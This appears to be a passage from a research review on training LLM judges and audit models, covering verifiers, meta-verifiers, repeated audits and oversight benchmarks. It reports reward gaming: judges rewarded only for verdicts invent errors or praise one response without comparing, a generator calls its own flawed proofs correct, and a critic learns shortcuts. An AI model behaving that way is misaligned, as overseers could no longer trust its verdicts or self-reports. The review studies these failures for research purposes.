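*StepWiser* compares supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on ProcessBench, which tests whether a judge can find the first wrong step in a solution to a math problem. A 1.5-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on a filtered set of its own critiques scored 23.1. The same model trained by reinforcement learning to write critiques in the same format scored 36.2. This gap, along with the early levelling off of the fine-tuned model's training loss, suggests that a fixed set of a model's own critiques soon stops being useful. The result is little evidence about fine-tuning on critiques from experts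 or a stronger model, since neither was used here.

### A judge of coding agents, before and after each stage

Developers still commonly use both stages. In *SWE-CRITIX*, Hu and Chong (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to judge whether a coding agent had fixed a software issue. The judge reads the full record of the agent's work, up to 64,000 tokens, and writes an analysis before its verdict.

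For SFT, GPT-5.5 compared a successful and a failed attempt at the same issue and explained the outcome of each. The researchers split these comparisons into 10,390 single-attempt examples because the judge evaluates one attempt at a time when deployed. For reinforcement learning, they used about 109,000 other attempts with no written analysis. The judge received a reward of +1 if its verdict agreed with the unit tests and −1 otherwise.

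The test set had 43,445 attempts. The last three columns follow from the counts that Hu and Chong report.

| Stage | Accuracy | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 57% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.7 |
| After SFT | 66% | 62% | 33% | 64.8 |
| After reinforcement learning | 78% | 64% | 15% | 73.2 |

About 66% of the attempts were successful, so a judge that approved everything would be as accurate as the SFT model. But accuracy understates the effect of SFT, which taught the model to reject failures and use the required format. The original model rejected only 68 attempts in the whole test set and gave no readable verdict on about 14% of the set. Reinforcement learning then cut the SFT model's false alarm rate by more than half but hardly changed its detection rate, so the finished judge still misses 36% of failed attempts.

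The second stage used ten times as many examples as SFT and took about 533 hours on 128 chips, while SFT took 15 hours on 128 chips of an earlier version. Some of the second stage's gain may come from the extra data and computation rather than the training method. On one of the three sources of test issues, the judge was 62% accurate, below the 68% it would have got by approving everything.

*Verify Less, Evolve More* (2026) trains a judge of ideas for machine learning experiments, and SFT raised the judge's accuracy more than reinforcement learning did. SFT on about 11,000 critiques from Google's Gemini raised the accuracy of a 9-billion-parameter model from 49.9% to 62.4%. GRPO on another 15,500 examples, labelled by running the experiments, then raised it to 66.7%.

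Hu and Chong reward their judge only for its verdict and have not yet examined whether its analyses are sound. Every token of an analysis receives the same reward, so a false reason that happens to precede a correct verdict becomes more likely. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) addresses a related weakness in subjective tasks, where a verdict depends on which criteria the judge considers. Its method uses written feedback that names the decisive criterion, and it outperformed reinforcement learning that rewarded only the verdict.

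### Why SFT usually comes first

Reinforcement learning can improve a model only if some of its samples are already better than others. StepWiser ran into this limit when its judge began to give the same verdict in all four samples. Training stalled after about 200 steps, until the update rule was changed. A model that can't produce a readable verdict has a similar problem from the start.

In *Optimizing Generative Ranking Relevance via Reinforcement Learning in Xiaohongshu Search* (2025), a judge of search results often ignored the steps in its instructions and reasoned unstably without SFT, so the developers first fine-tuned it on a stronger model's reasoning. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that a search agent also needed SFT before its outputs were well formed enough to grade. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), learning from a stronger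 judge's reasoning before reinforcement learning was important to the judges' effectiveness.

A judge can outperform the model it imitates when its developers can check the training examples, because selecting or guiding critiques with known outcomes can make the training set better than the teacher's usual output. In *Verify Less, Evolve More*, the 9-billion-parameter model scored 62.4% after SFT on Gemini's critiques, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 54.3% without training for the task. *What Broke & Why* also argues that a model trained by imitation can at best match its demonstrator, which is too strong for such judges.

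The first stage doesn't always require a stronger teacher. *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained judges that can run code while they check an answer. One version began with SFT on about 10,000 examples from Gemini 2.5 Flash. The other began with reinforcement learning, then sampled its own judgments and kept those with correct verdicts, valid formatting and working code. The original model then went through SFT on these judgments and another round of reinforcement learning, and the cycle repeated. The version without a teacher matched the other overall and did 1.2% better with a 4-billion-parameter model.

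## Checking the critique with a second verifier and repeated audits

An audit model rewarded only for the right score can invent an error in a flawed trace and still earn the full reward. An expert would give the 16/64 trace a score of 0. One critique gives it 0 because step 2 cancels a digit that isn't a factor. Another gives it 0 based on the false claim that step 1 miscopies the fraction. Both earn the same reward, so training encourages the false reason as much as the true one. A policy that received the second critique would recheck step 1 and leave the cancellation unchanged.

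Researchers call such errors hallucinated. The two main remedies they have tried are checking the critique with a second model and auditing the same trace repeatedly.

### The meta-verifier in DeepSeekMath-V2

Shao and colleagues addressed this problem in November 2025 with DeepSeekMath-V2, DeepSeek's model for writing and checking mathematical proofs. They collected 17,503 problems from the Art of Problem Solving website and had an earlier DeepSeek model write proofs. Mathematicians scored a sample of the proofs 0, 0.5 or 1 using the rubric described earlier.

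The verifier reads a problem and a proof, describes any issues and gives a score $s'$. If the expert's score is $s$, the reward is

$$R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|,$$

so a score that is off by 0.5 earns half the reward. A format reward of 0 or 1 multiplies this. Neither reward depends on whether the issues exist.

The researchers therefore had experts rate the verifier's critiques, and trained a meta-verifier by reinforcement learning to predict those ratings. It reads the problem, the proof and the critique. A critique gets 0 if all the errors it reports are unfounded and 0.5 if only some are. If all of them hold up, it gets 1, or 0.5 if it is badly worded or its score doesn't fit the errors. The verifier then trained further with the combined reward

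$$R_V = R_{\text{format}} \times R_{\text{score}} \times R_{\text{meta}}.$$

Five critiques of the 16/64 trace would earn the following rewards, assuming correct formatting and an accurate meta-verifier:

| Critique | Score given | $R_{\text{score}}$ | $R_{\text{meta}}$ | Combined reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 2 cancels a digit that isn't a factor | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Step 1 miscopies the fraction | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
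| Both of these claims | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Step 2 is invalid, but the error is minor | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| No errors | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The last row follows from an explicit rule that the meta-verifier must accept any critique reporting no errors, even if the proof contains obvious ones. The meta-verifier checks only the errors a critique states, so the expert's score has to penalize the errors the critique misses.

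Other second-level judges have a different scope. *ScalePRM* (2025) includes a prompt that also tells the second judge to find errors the first judge missed, which means searching the solution again. Kong and colleagues reward their verifier for agreeing with experts' annotations. RADO's audit model works without the trace.

On held-out proofs, the average quality of the verifier's critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores stayed just as accurate. But the quality ratings came from the meta-verifier, which the verifier had been trained to get high ratings from. Some of the improvement may therefore come from critiques that get higher ratings without being more accurate. The average also includes critiques that report no errors, which can still be rated 1. New expert ratings would be better evidence.

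### Comparing a judge's reasons with a reference

Two studies of judges that choose the better of two responses used a more independent measure. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, compared each judge's reasons with a reference explanation. These are their results for Qwen3-14B on HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences:

| Training | Correct verdicts | Correct verdicts with unsound reasons |
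|---|---|---|
| None | 74.1% | 40.0% |
| Reinforcement learning, verdict reward only | 75.5% | 46.9% |
| Reinforcement learning, verdict and reasons must both be right | 76.3% | 29.2% |

Rewarding the judge only for its verdicts made the verdicts slightly better and the reasons worse. During training, gpt-oss-120b checked the reasons, while Gemini 3 Pro did the final evaluation, so the judge wasn't trained against the model that evaluated it. However, Gemini also prepared the reference explanations for both training and evaluation, which could favour judges that reason like Gemini.

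The soundness of a judge's reasons also seems to matter when the judge trains a policy. Across the judges that Lai and colleagues tested, the share of verdicts that were right for the right reason correlated with the trained policies' performance at 0.92 to 0.96, compared with 0.22 to 0.38 for verdict accuracy alone. The comparison covers only a handful of judges.

In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) split human-written explanations into separate points and measured the share that a judge also raised. Training on verdicts alone lowered this share from 0.25 to 0.21. Multiplying the verdict reward by a reward for matching the human reasons raised it to 0.37. The combined reward also made verdicts more accurate, with a 14-billion-parameter model averaging 82.9% on two benchmarks, against 76.8% with the verdict reward alone.

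The judge trained only on verdicts learned an easier way to earn its reward, which was to praise one response without comparing it with the other. The share of its reasons that did this rose from 18% to 62%. Rewarding only the reasons also failed, because the judge then gave verdicts that contradicted them. The benefit was much smaller on creative writing, which the training hadn't covered, where the share of human points matched rose only from 0.24 to 0.25.

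Both methods need reference explanations, which are expensive if people write them. In *Judging the Justification* (2026), Sun, Bai and colleagues avoid this by checking whether a justification is valid and supports its verdict. When several sampled judgments reach the same correct verdict, the judge learns to prefer the better-justified ones. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) instead requires each critique to include a "witness", which is evidence that is easy to check, such as a counterexample or a failing test. For the 16/64 trace, the witness could be 13/39, where the same rule fails.

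### Labelling proofs without experts

As DeepSeek's proof writer improved, its errors became harder to find and expert labels took longer to produce. Shao and colleagues replaced the experts with this procedure:

1. Generate *n* independent analyses of each proof.
2. For every analysis that reports an issue (a score of 0 or 0.5), generate *m* meta-verifications. The analysis is valid if a majority of them confirm it.
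3. Find the lowest score that any analysis gave. If at least *k* analyses with that score are valid, label the proof with it.
4. If no analysis has a confirmed issue, label the proof 1.
5. Discard any other proof or send it to an expert.

Suppose *n* is 8, *m* is 5 and *k* is 2. Five analyses of the 16/64 trace approve it, two reject it for cancelling the sixes and one rejects it for miscopying the fraction. The meta-verifications confirm both objections to the cancellation and dismiss the miscopying objection. Two valid analyses give the lowest score, so the trace is labelled 0. A majority vote of the eight analyses would have approved it.

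This procedure replaced human labelling entirely in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues report that the labels agreed well with expert judgments in quality checks, but give no figure. Step 4 labels a flawed proof 1 if every analysis misses the error, and the next verifier then learns to approve that error. Step 5 may remove some of the hardest proofs.

### Results in proof writing

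The researchers used the verifier's scores as the reward for a proof generator. At first, the generator tended to call its own proofs correct even when the verifier could easily find flaws. The researchers therefore had it assess each proof it wrote, and based 24% of its reward on how accurate that assessment was. A generator that wrote a worthless proof could still receive a reward of 0.24 by describing the proof's errors accurately, but received nothing if it claimed the proof was correct.

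For the hardest problems, the system started with 64 proofs and analysed each one 64 times. It revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds, or until one passed all 64 analyses. Experts graded the final proofs:

| Competition | Result |
|---|---|
| IMO 2025 | 5 of 6 problems solved |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 solved, partial credit on another |
| Putnam 2024 (undergraduate) | 118 of 120 points; the best human score was 90 |

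These grades are independent evidence that the whole system worked. They don't show how much the meta-verifier contributed, because the researchers didn't test a generator trained without it.

### The arithmetic of repeated audits

Accepting a trace only if every audit passes it is a common rule. In *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (2025), the verifier had to pass a solution five times. If one audit has detection rate *D* and false alarm rate *F*, and the audits' mistakes are independent, the rates for *n* audits are

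$$D_n = 1 - (1-D)^n, \qquad F_n = 1 - (1-F)^n.$$

A flawed trace passes only if all *n* audits miss the flaw, while a sound trace fails if any audit raises a false alarm. With eight audits, a per-audit detection rate of 60% rises to 99.9%, and a per-audit false alarm rate of 5% rises to 34%.

Independence is a strong assumption. Suppose that no audit can see a share *b* of the flaws, perhaps because the model believes that cancelling digits is valid. If one audit detects a share *d* of the remaining flaws, then

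$$D_n = (1-b)\left[1-(1-d)^n\right],$$

which can never exceed $1-b$. In the table, one audit still detects 60% of all flaws, but the last two columns assume that 10% of flaws are invisible. The last column also assumes that only 20% of the policy's traces are sound.

| Audits | False alarm rate | Detection rate, independent | Detection rate, 10% invisible | Accepted traces that are sound, 10% invisible |
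|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 60% | 60% | 37% |
| 2 | 10% | 84% | 80% | 53% |
| 4 | 19% | 97% | 89% | 65% |
| 8 | 34% | 99.9% | 90% | 62% |
| 16 | 56% | Over 99.9% | 90% | 52% |

If eight audits were fully independent, 99.6% of accepted traces would be sound. With the blind spot, the share is only 62%, and further audits lower it. Once the audits have caught nearly all the flaws they can detect, repeating them mostly discards sound traces, while traces with undetectable flaws keep passing.

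Meta-verification can reduce false alarms. Suppose a meta-verifier dismisses 80% of the false alarms and keeps 95% of the valid detections. Each audit then has a detection rate of 57% and a false alarm rate of 1%. Over eight independent audits, these rates rise to 99.9% and 8%. The meta-verifier doesn't help with the blind spot, because the audits report no error there for it to check.

### How repeated audits perform in practice

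Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, tested the rule on olympiad proofs. Majority voting barely helped. If each audit has a 40% chance of catching an error, a majority of nine independent audits will catch it only 27% of the time, whereas at least one will catch it 99% of the time. Rejecting a proof after any objection worked much better:

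| Model | Balanced F1, one audit | Balanced F1, twelve audits | Balanced F1, progressive audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 78 | 87 | 85 |
| Qwen3-30B | 52 | 77 | 79 |

The progressive method first audits the whole proof, then its halves, then smaller parts, and stops once it finds an error. It used between a fifth and a third as many tokens as twelve full audits.

GPT-5-mini scored higher than it could have if its repeated audits were independent. It accepted 92.3% of the sound proofs in one audit, so only 38% of them would pass twelve independent audits, which would limit balanced F1 to 55. To reach 87, the model must have accepted at least 77%, so its objections were concentrated on a small number of the supposedly sound proofs.

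Some of those proofs were probably flawed. The researchers read objections that several models, using the progressive method, had raised to proofs labelled correct. Of 20 objections from GPT-5-mini, ten identified critical errors that the human graders had missed, six were minor and four were nonsense. Two of 20 objections from GPT-5 were nonsense, compared with 18 of 20 from Qwen3-30B. With a strong audit model, strict acceptance rules therefore wrongly reject fewer proofs than the benchmark results imply, but many of a weak model's objections really are false alarms.

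Repeated audits still miss many errors in harder material. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) collected 100 mathematics papers containing 109 errors that their authors had later acknowledged. Eight runs of GPT-5.4 mini together missed roughly 40% of these errors. The researchers also tested GPT-5.5 on 16 AI-written proofs of research problems, in which referees had found 24 errors. One run found 54% of the errors, and further runs added almost nothing, whereas eight runs would have found 99.8% if each run's misses had been independent of the others'.

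Changing how the model read the proof helped more. Barkallah and colleagues had it rewrite each proof as short modules, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument, and check every module separately. On the 16 research proofs, the model found 66% of the errors in one run and 71% with repeated runs. The proofs contained only 24 errors, so the difference between 54% and 66% is about three errors.

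### Blind spots that different models share

Using several models should help if they make different mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates how much a panel gains with the formula

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho},$$

where *k* is the number of judges and $\rho$ the average correlation between their errors. For nine judges with a correlation of 0.391, this gives about 2.2, so the panel was worth little more than two independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, that would be expected on fewer than one.

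A better second verifier may still share the first one's errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more strongly correlated between accurate models, and between models with the same developer or base architecture. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated a specialized judge's most confident errors in 96% of verdicts, when about 50% would be expected from their usual tendencies. That sample was chosen to contain confident errors, so it provides little evidence about ordinary ones. NVIDIA's olympiad judges and the outside jury also shared a blind spot on two IMO proofs.

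### Who checks the meta-verifier?

A meta-verifier can make mistakes, and so can a third model added to check it. The usual reply is that confirming a stated error is easier than finding one, so each level should be more reliable than the one below. Shao and colleagues write that meta-verification is easier than finding issues and that models learn it from fewer examples. Nie and colleagues' experiment supports the first claim, since their model was much better at judging one proposed error than at judging a whole solution.

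*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea on 32 people. Some answered exam questions, others did so after reading two earlier solutions, and others after also reading two critiques of those solutions. On mathematics questions, accuracy rose from 66% to 83% to 91% across the three groups, while the time taken stayed about the same.

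Much of this gain comes from seeing more people's work. Across five kinds of question, the last group scored between zero and four points higher than a majority vote of critiques that took similar total effort. The participants were also choosing an answer, which is a different task from deciding whether a stated error exists.

The language models in the study gained little from higher levels of critique. When given two wrong critiques, Gemma 2 9B reached the right answer only 4.8% of the time, and Qwen2.5 14B only 1.6%. Both models are old and had no special training for the task, but the result shows how a second level of critique can carry over mistakes from the first.

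The reply is therefore strongest for invented errors, because they give the meta-verifier a specific claim to test. Developers can also measure the meta-verifier's reliability directly by having experts rate a new sample of critiques, then counting how many false objections it confirms and how many valid ones it dismisses. To find missed errors, they need experts to read traces that every audit accepted.

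## How accurately trained audit models find errors

Researchers can count the errors an audit model misses only if experts have already marked the errors in the traces. Chujie Zheng and colleagues built ProcessBench, the first-error test used in the *StepWiser* comparison, to provide such traces, and presented it at the Association for Computational Linguistics' 2025 meeting. Later benchmarks use harder problems and more complete labels.

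A model-written proof in AdvancedMathBench shows why labels that stop at the first error are not enough. The proof is meant to show that, among smooth closed curves enclosing a given area, the circle has the shortest perimeter. Step 5 mixes up two sign conventions, which is easy to fix. Step 9 assumes that a shortest curve exists, and the argument fails unless this is proved. A judge that reports step 5 would get full marks on a first-error benchmark even if it missed the problem in step 9.

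### AdvancedMathBench

Kong and colleagues released AdvancedMathBench in July 2026. Models write proofs for 245 problems in one part and judge 888 model-written proofs in the other. The problems come from university courses, doctoral qualifying exams, textbooks and a student contest. For each of the 888 proofs, experts recorded the first fatal error, any recoverable errors before it, an explanation and suggested corrections.

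The researchers chose proofs that are hard to judge. They had Intern-S2-Preview, an open-weight model with 35 billion parameters, check each candidate proof several times and kept the plausible ones on which its verdicts varied. Detection rates would probably be higher on an ordinary sample of proofs.

Judges get two sets of scores, one for the verdict alone and one that also takes the stated reasons into account. For the second, gpt-oss-120b compares the judge's critique with the experts' annotations and gives it 0, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. This comparison is fairly easy when the annotations are available, and the model agreed with experts 96.7% of the time. Under its instructions, critiques of the proof about circles would score as follows:

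| Critique | Score |
|---|---|
| Accepts the proof | 0 |
| Rejects it, naming only the sign convention in step 5 | 0.5 |
| Rejects it, naming only the missing existence proof in step 9 | 0.75 |
| Rejects it, naming both errors and no false ones | 1 |

If only the verdict counted, all three rejections would earn the same credit. The table below gives results for some of the models tested, which were all prompted without being trained for the task. All figures are percentages except balanced F1, which is on a scale of 0 to 100.

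| Judge | False alarm rate | Detection rate, verdict only | Detection rate, reasons checked | Balanced F1, verdict only | Balanced F1, reasons checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 21.9 | 70.6 | 55.8 | 74.1 | 65.1 |
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 21.1 | 73.3 | 55.1 | 76.0 | 64.9 |
| GLM-5.2 | 17.5 | 66.9 | 51.5 | 73.9 | 63.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 8.5 | 55.2 | 43.0 | 68.9 | 58.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.0 | 49.0 | 39.1 | 64.4 | 55.2 |
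| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.6 | 37.9 | 35.0 | 54.4 | 51.0 |
| Intern-S2-Preview | 4.8 | 38.7 | 30.7 | 55.0 | 46.4 |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the best balanced F1 with reasons checked, at 65.1, though its lead over GPT-5.5 is too small to mean much. Scoring only the verdict inflates the scores of every judge in the table, especially the strict ones. A judge that rejects many proofs will reject some flawed ones because of a harmless detail or a nonexistent error. GPT-5.5's detection rate fell by 18 points when its reasons were also scored, compared with 3 points for Claude Opus 4.8, a lenient judge.

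Even scores that account for the model's reasons may overstate how often it finds the main error. According to the paper, benchmark scoring uses the four values, so DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 55.8% seems to be its average score on flawed proofs rather than the share in which it found the main error. The model rejected 70.6% of the flawed proofs, so its average score per rejection would be 0.79. If every rejection scored either 0.5 or 1, it would have identified the main error in only about 41% of flawed proofs.

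GPT-5.5 and Intern-S2-Preview both had the most trouble with errors in reasoning, such as unjustified leaps, and with incomplete arguments. These two kinds of error made up 88% of the flawed proofs that GPT-5.5 accepted. A model can also overlook a kind of error that it rarely makes itself. Incomplete arguments and other structural errors caused only 2 of GPT-5.5's own 94 failed proofs, but they accounted for 22% of the flawed proofs it accepted.

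Nearly all of GPT-5.5's false alarms came from being too strict, such as treating a conventional omission as a real gap. When the benchmark checks reasons, the experts' standard counts a proof with only recoverable errors as flawed, so a judge can lose credit for forgiving a slip in notation or for objecting to an acceptable shortcut.

Models that wrote better proofs tended to be stricter judges. On 31 exam problems that appear in both parts of the benchmark, the 11 models' proof-writing scores had a rank correlation of 0.78 with their error detection rates and −0.49 with their acceptance of valid proofs. These two effects largely cancel, so proof-writing scores had a correlation of only 0.21 with balanced F1.

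These results are for models from mid-2026, and current models may well score higher. GPT-5.5 is no longer OpenAI's latest model, since the company's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) is dated November 17.

### A verifier trained on expert annotations

Kong and colleagues also trained a verifier, starting from Intern-S2-Preview, to grade the proof-writing half of the benchmark, because hiring experts to read every new model's proofs would be too expensive.

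1. **Annotation.** Experts annotated more proofs, chosen in the same way as the benchmark's. With the existing labels, this gave about 2,000 annotated proofs.
2. **Repair.** Most of these proofs were flawed, so the researchers gave the experts' corrections to the models that had written them and asked for revised versions. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GPT-5.5 and similar models checked the results, which added about 1,200 proofs labelled valid.
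3. **Reinforcement learning.** The verifier trained by GRPO. Its reward was the score of 0, 0.5, 0.75 or 1 from the comparison with the experts' annotations.
4. **Repeated passes.** The finished verifier reads each proof eight times and accepts it only if all eight passes do.

The second step probably introduced some mislabelled proofs. On the benchmark, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.5 each accepted more than a quarter of flawed proofs, so a repaired proof could pass their check and still contain an error.

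The researchers tested each addition on 94 proofs that they had kept out of training. All of these figures score the verdict alone.

| Verifier | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, prompted | 75.8% | 35.0% | 69.9 |
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort), prompted | 80.0% | 36.8% | 70.6 |
| Intern-S2-Preview before training | 51.6% | 23.9% | 61.5 |
| Trained with a reward for the verdict only | 67.3% | 34.5% | 66.4 |
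| Trained with a reward for verdict and reasons | 72.1% | 33.9% | 69.0 |
| The same, with more difficult annotated proofs | 79.8% | 43.2% | 66.4 |
| The same, with repaired proofs added | 77.0% | 18.6% | 79.1 |
| The same, with eight passes | 85.0% | 20.6% | 82.1 |

The right comparison for the final score of 82.1 is GPT-5.5's 70.6 on the same proofs. The 65.1 in the previous table isn't comparable because it takes reasons into account and covers the full benchmark.

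Adding repaired proofs helped most, raising balanced F1 by 12.7 points, while rewarding reasons as well as verdicts raised it by only 2.6. Rewarding reasons may have improved the critiques more than the verdicts, but the researchers report no scores for the trained verifier that check whether its reasons were correct, so its 85% detection rate could include proofs it rejected for false reasons.

The verifier's lead over GPT-5.5 comes mainly from accepting more valid proofs. Its detection rate for flawed proofs is only 5 points higher, which is two or three proofs if about half of the 94 are flawed. Some of the lead also comes from using eight passes. With a single pass, the verifier scored 79.1.

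The comparison may also favour the trained verifier in other ways. According to the paper's notes on its prompts, only the verification pipeline receives a reference solution, and the paper doesn't say whether GPT-5.5 had one in this test. The researchers describe the result as generalization to unseen proofs, not unseen problems, so the verifier may have trained on other proofs of the same theorems. Intern-S2-Preview's starting score is low partly because the researchers picked proofs on which that model was inconsistent.

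Even so, a gain of about 20 points from a few thousand examples is large. The result is also better than that of SWE-CRITIX, the judge of coding agents, which misses 36% of failed attempts after far more training. However, the tasks are too different for a close comparison.

### Grading olympiad proofs from 0 to 7

Grading requires more of a judge than giving a verdict, because the judge has to decide how serious each error is. In October 2026, Ospanov and colleagues tested 20 models on grading, using their 48 olympiad solutions with inserted errors. Each error, such as an unjustified use of a lemma, was meant to lose the solution a particular number of points under a marking scheme.

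The two experts agreed with a weighted kappa of 0.76, above the 0.70 that guidelines for automated scoring in education treat as acceptable. No model reached 0.70, even with a reference solution and a marking scheme. The best model scored 0.53 without them. A judge without these materials has to work out how the problem should be solved before it can identify what a solution lacks.

Some smaller models, including GPT-5-mini, did better without the extra material. The researchers found that these models often could not follow the reference solution and made up claims about it.

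To produce more examples, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 insert errors into correct proofs, then critique and revise its attempts until the flaws matched a target grade. They then fine-tuned two Qwen3.5 models on these proofs. In the table, a positive bias means that the model gave too many points on average.

| Model and setting | Kappa before → after SFT | Bias in points before → after SFT |
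|---|---|---|
| 9B, with reference and marking scheme | 0.02 → 0.35 | +3.23 → +0.27 |
| 27B, with reference and marking scheme | 0.36 → 0.47 | +1.54 → +0.77 |
| 9B, without them | 0.06 → 0.07 | +0.63 → +0.39 |
| 27B, without them | −0.11 → 0.06 | −3.40 → +0.21 |

SFT brought the average grade close to the right level in every setting. Without a reference, though, agreement on individual proofs stayed near zero, so the models did not reliably distinguish stronger proofs from weaker ones. Even the gains with a reference may be overstated, because the training proofs came from four competitions that included the 2025 USA olympiad. The models also ran with their reasoning mode off, which probably lowered all of these scores.

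**Defending every grade.** The researchers also tried a method that needs no training, called MABGrader. A model first writes a justification for each grade from 0 to 7. The same model then acts as a judge and rates how fair a justification is. At round *t*, the method examines the grade *g* with the highest value of

$$\hat{\mu}_g + c\sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{N_g}},$$

where $\hat{\mu}_g$ is the average rating that grade has received, on a scale from 0 to 1, and $N_g$ is the number of times the judge has examined it. The first term favours grades that look fair, and the second favours grades that the judge has seldom considered. The constant *c* sets the balance between them. This spends most of the computation on the grades still in contention.

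Instead of asking a model what grade a proof deserves, MABGrader asks it a series of narrower questions about whether a given grade is fair, given the reasons for it. That should help if, as Nie and colleagues found, models are better at judging a stated claim than at searching for errors. Across four models, MABGrader's average kappa was 0.55, compared with 0.45 for a majority vote of 16 ordinary gradings with the best of three prompts. Gemini 3 Pro's kappa rose from 0.46 to 0.63, while that of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the best of the four, stayed at 0.66. MABGrader also depends on a reference solution and a marking scheme, so it can't help when these are missing, which is when judges do worst.

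With only 48 solutions, small differences between models mean little. The errors are also planted, and Wu and colleagues' experiments with multiplication and sudoku suggest that success on planted errors may not carry over to natural ones.

### Proposals with no right answer

Experts can usually agree on whether a proof is valid, but they agree much less about whether a research idea is worth pursuing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested whether models could predict which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher would prefer.

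Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored them from 1 to 5. Pairs of researchers then discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. Other researchers agreed with the initial preferences only 53% of the time. Agreement rose to 68% for preferences that a researcher held with strong confidence after the discussion.

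The benchmark keeps only the 92 clearest pairs, in which a confident researcher's scores for the two proposals differed by at least two points. To estimate human accuracy, Baig and colleagues compared the labels with scores from researchers who had not taken part in the same discussion, and found 77% agreement.

The best of 19 models, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the labels 60% of the time. The other 18, including later releases such as Opus 5 and Kimi K3, scored within two standard deviations of chance. Random choices on 92 pairs would score 50% on average, with a standard deviation of about 5 points, so the best of 19 models choosing independently at random would reach 60% about half the time. Fable 5's score rose with reasoning effort, which is some evidence of real ability. It went from 48% to 60%, and from 46% to 58% when the model scored one proposal at a time. No other model improved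 with effort in both settings.

The researchers identified two sources of error. Swapping the order of the proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, despite instructions not to. Removing the question improved accuracy by 17 percentage points on pairs of proposals that answered the same question, but there were only 18 such pairs, so the gain was about three more correct choices.

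Showing the models examples of researchers' preferences helped some models but not others. The models' explanations suggest this is because some of them used the examples to look up which techniques a particular researcher liked, instead of learning what makes a proposal good.

The human figure also has weaknesses. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that both sides had too few resources to form a considered opinion. The paper's schedule supports this objection for the researchers, who had about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion. An audit model trained on such labels would learn to predict quick impressions, which may differ from the same researchers' conclusions after a week. Nobody knows yet which proposals would have led to good research.

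All of these models were only prompted, and training might help. The conceptual reasoning judge described earlier improved a good deal after SFT on a few hundred expert ratings, and many questions in that area also have no agreed answer.

### Can a weaker model audit a stronger one?

Developers of the strongest models may have no stronger model to use as a judge. Two papers from 2026 tested critics on different tasks and reached seemingly opposite conclusions about whether a weaker model is good enough.

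In *TraceForge*, Wang (2026) wanted to write reasoning traces for answers from models that hide their reasoning. A generator model wrote the traces, and a critic learned to tell them from genuine ones. The generator would then train against the critic. Wang first tried a critic smaller than the generator, but it learned shortcuts within a few hundred steps. It scored well on held-out pairs but gave the generator nothing useful to learn from, so Wang switched to a critic at least as large as the generator.

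The high held-out score is a warning for developers of audit models, because a superficial cue that separates the two classes will work on both sets if the held-out traces come from the same source as the training traces. The result is less informative about finding errors, since forged traces can be sound and genuine ones can be wrong. The paper describes the failure in a few sentences and omits the smaller critic's size and scores, so the evidence is more anecdotal than experimental.

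In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, a weak model read a stronger model's answer and suggested improvements, and the stronger model then revised the answer. The critic's job was easier because it did not have to give a verdict and the stronger model could ignore bad advice. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly with one attempt.

| Test | Critic and policy | Policy alone | After critique and revision |
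|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | Phi-4-mini (3.8B), Phi-4 (14B) | 50.5 | 52.0 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | Phi-4-mini (3.8B), Phi-4 (14B) | 61.6 | 72.1 |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-8B | 71.7 | 75.0 |

The gain on AIME is two problems out of 60. The gain on IFEval is larger but may owe little to the critic, because the experiment didn't test how well the policy does when it revises its answer without a critique. Another test in the paper also suggests this. The researchers took critiques that had turned a right answer into a wrong one and reused them on the policy's other answers. Given 16 attempts at each IFEval question, the policy got at least one right 88.0% of the time with these harmful critiques, 90.8% with the normal ones, and 77.8% with no revision. But on GPQA Diamond, harmful critiques removed the whole benefit, so the quality of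 the advice mattered more there.

The researchers then used the critiques to train the policy to give, without seeing a critique, the token probabilities it would have given with one. Average accuracy on 121 held-out science questions rose from 38.2% to 42.7% after six passes through the data, then fell to 39.3% after ten. The 42.7% figure comes from the best of ten checkpoints, which the researchers selected using the same 121 questions.

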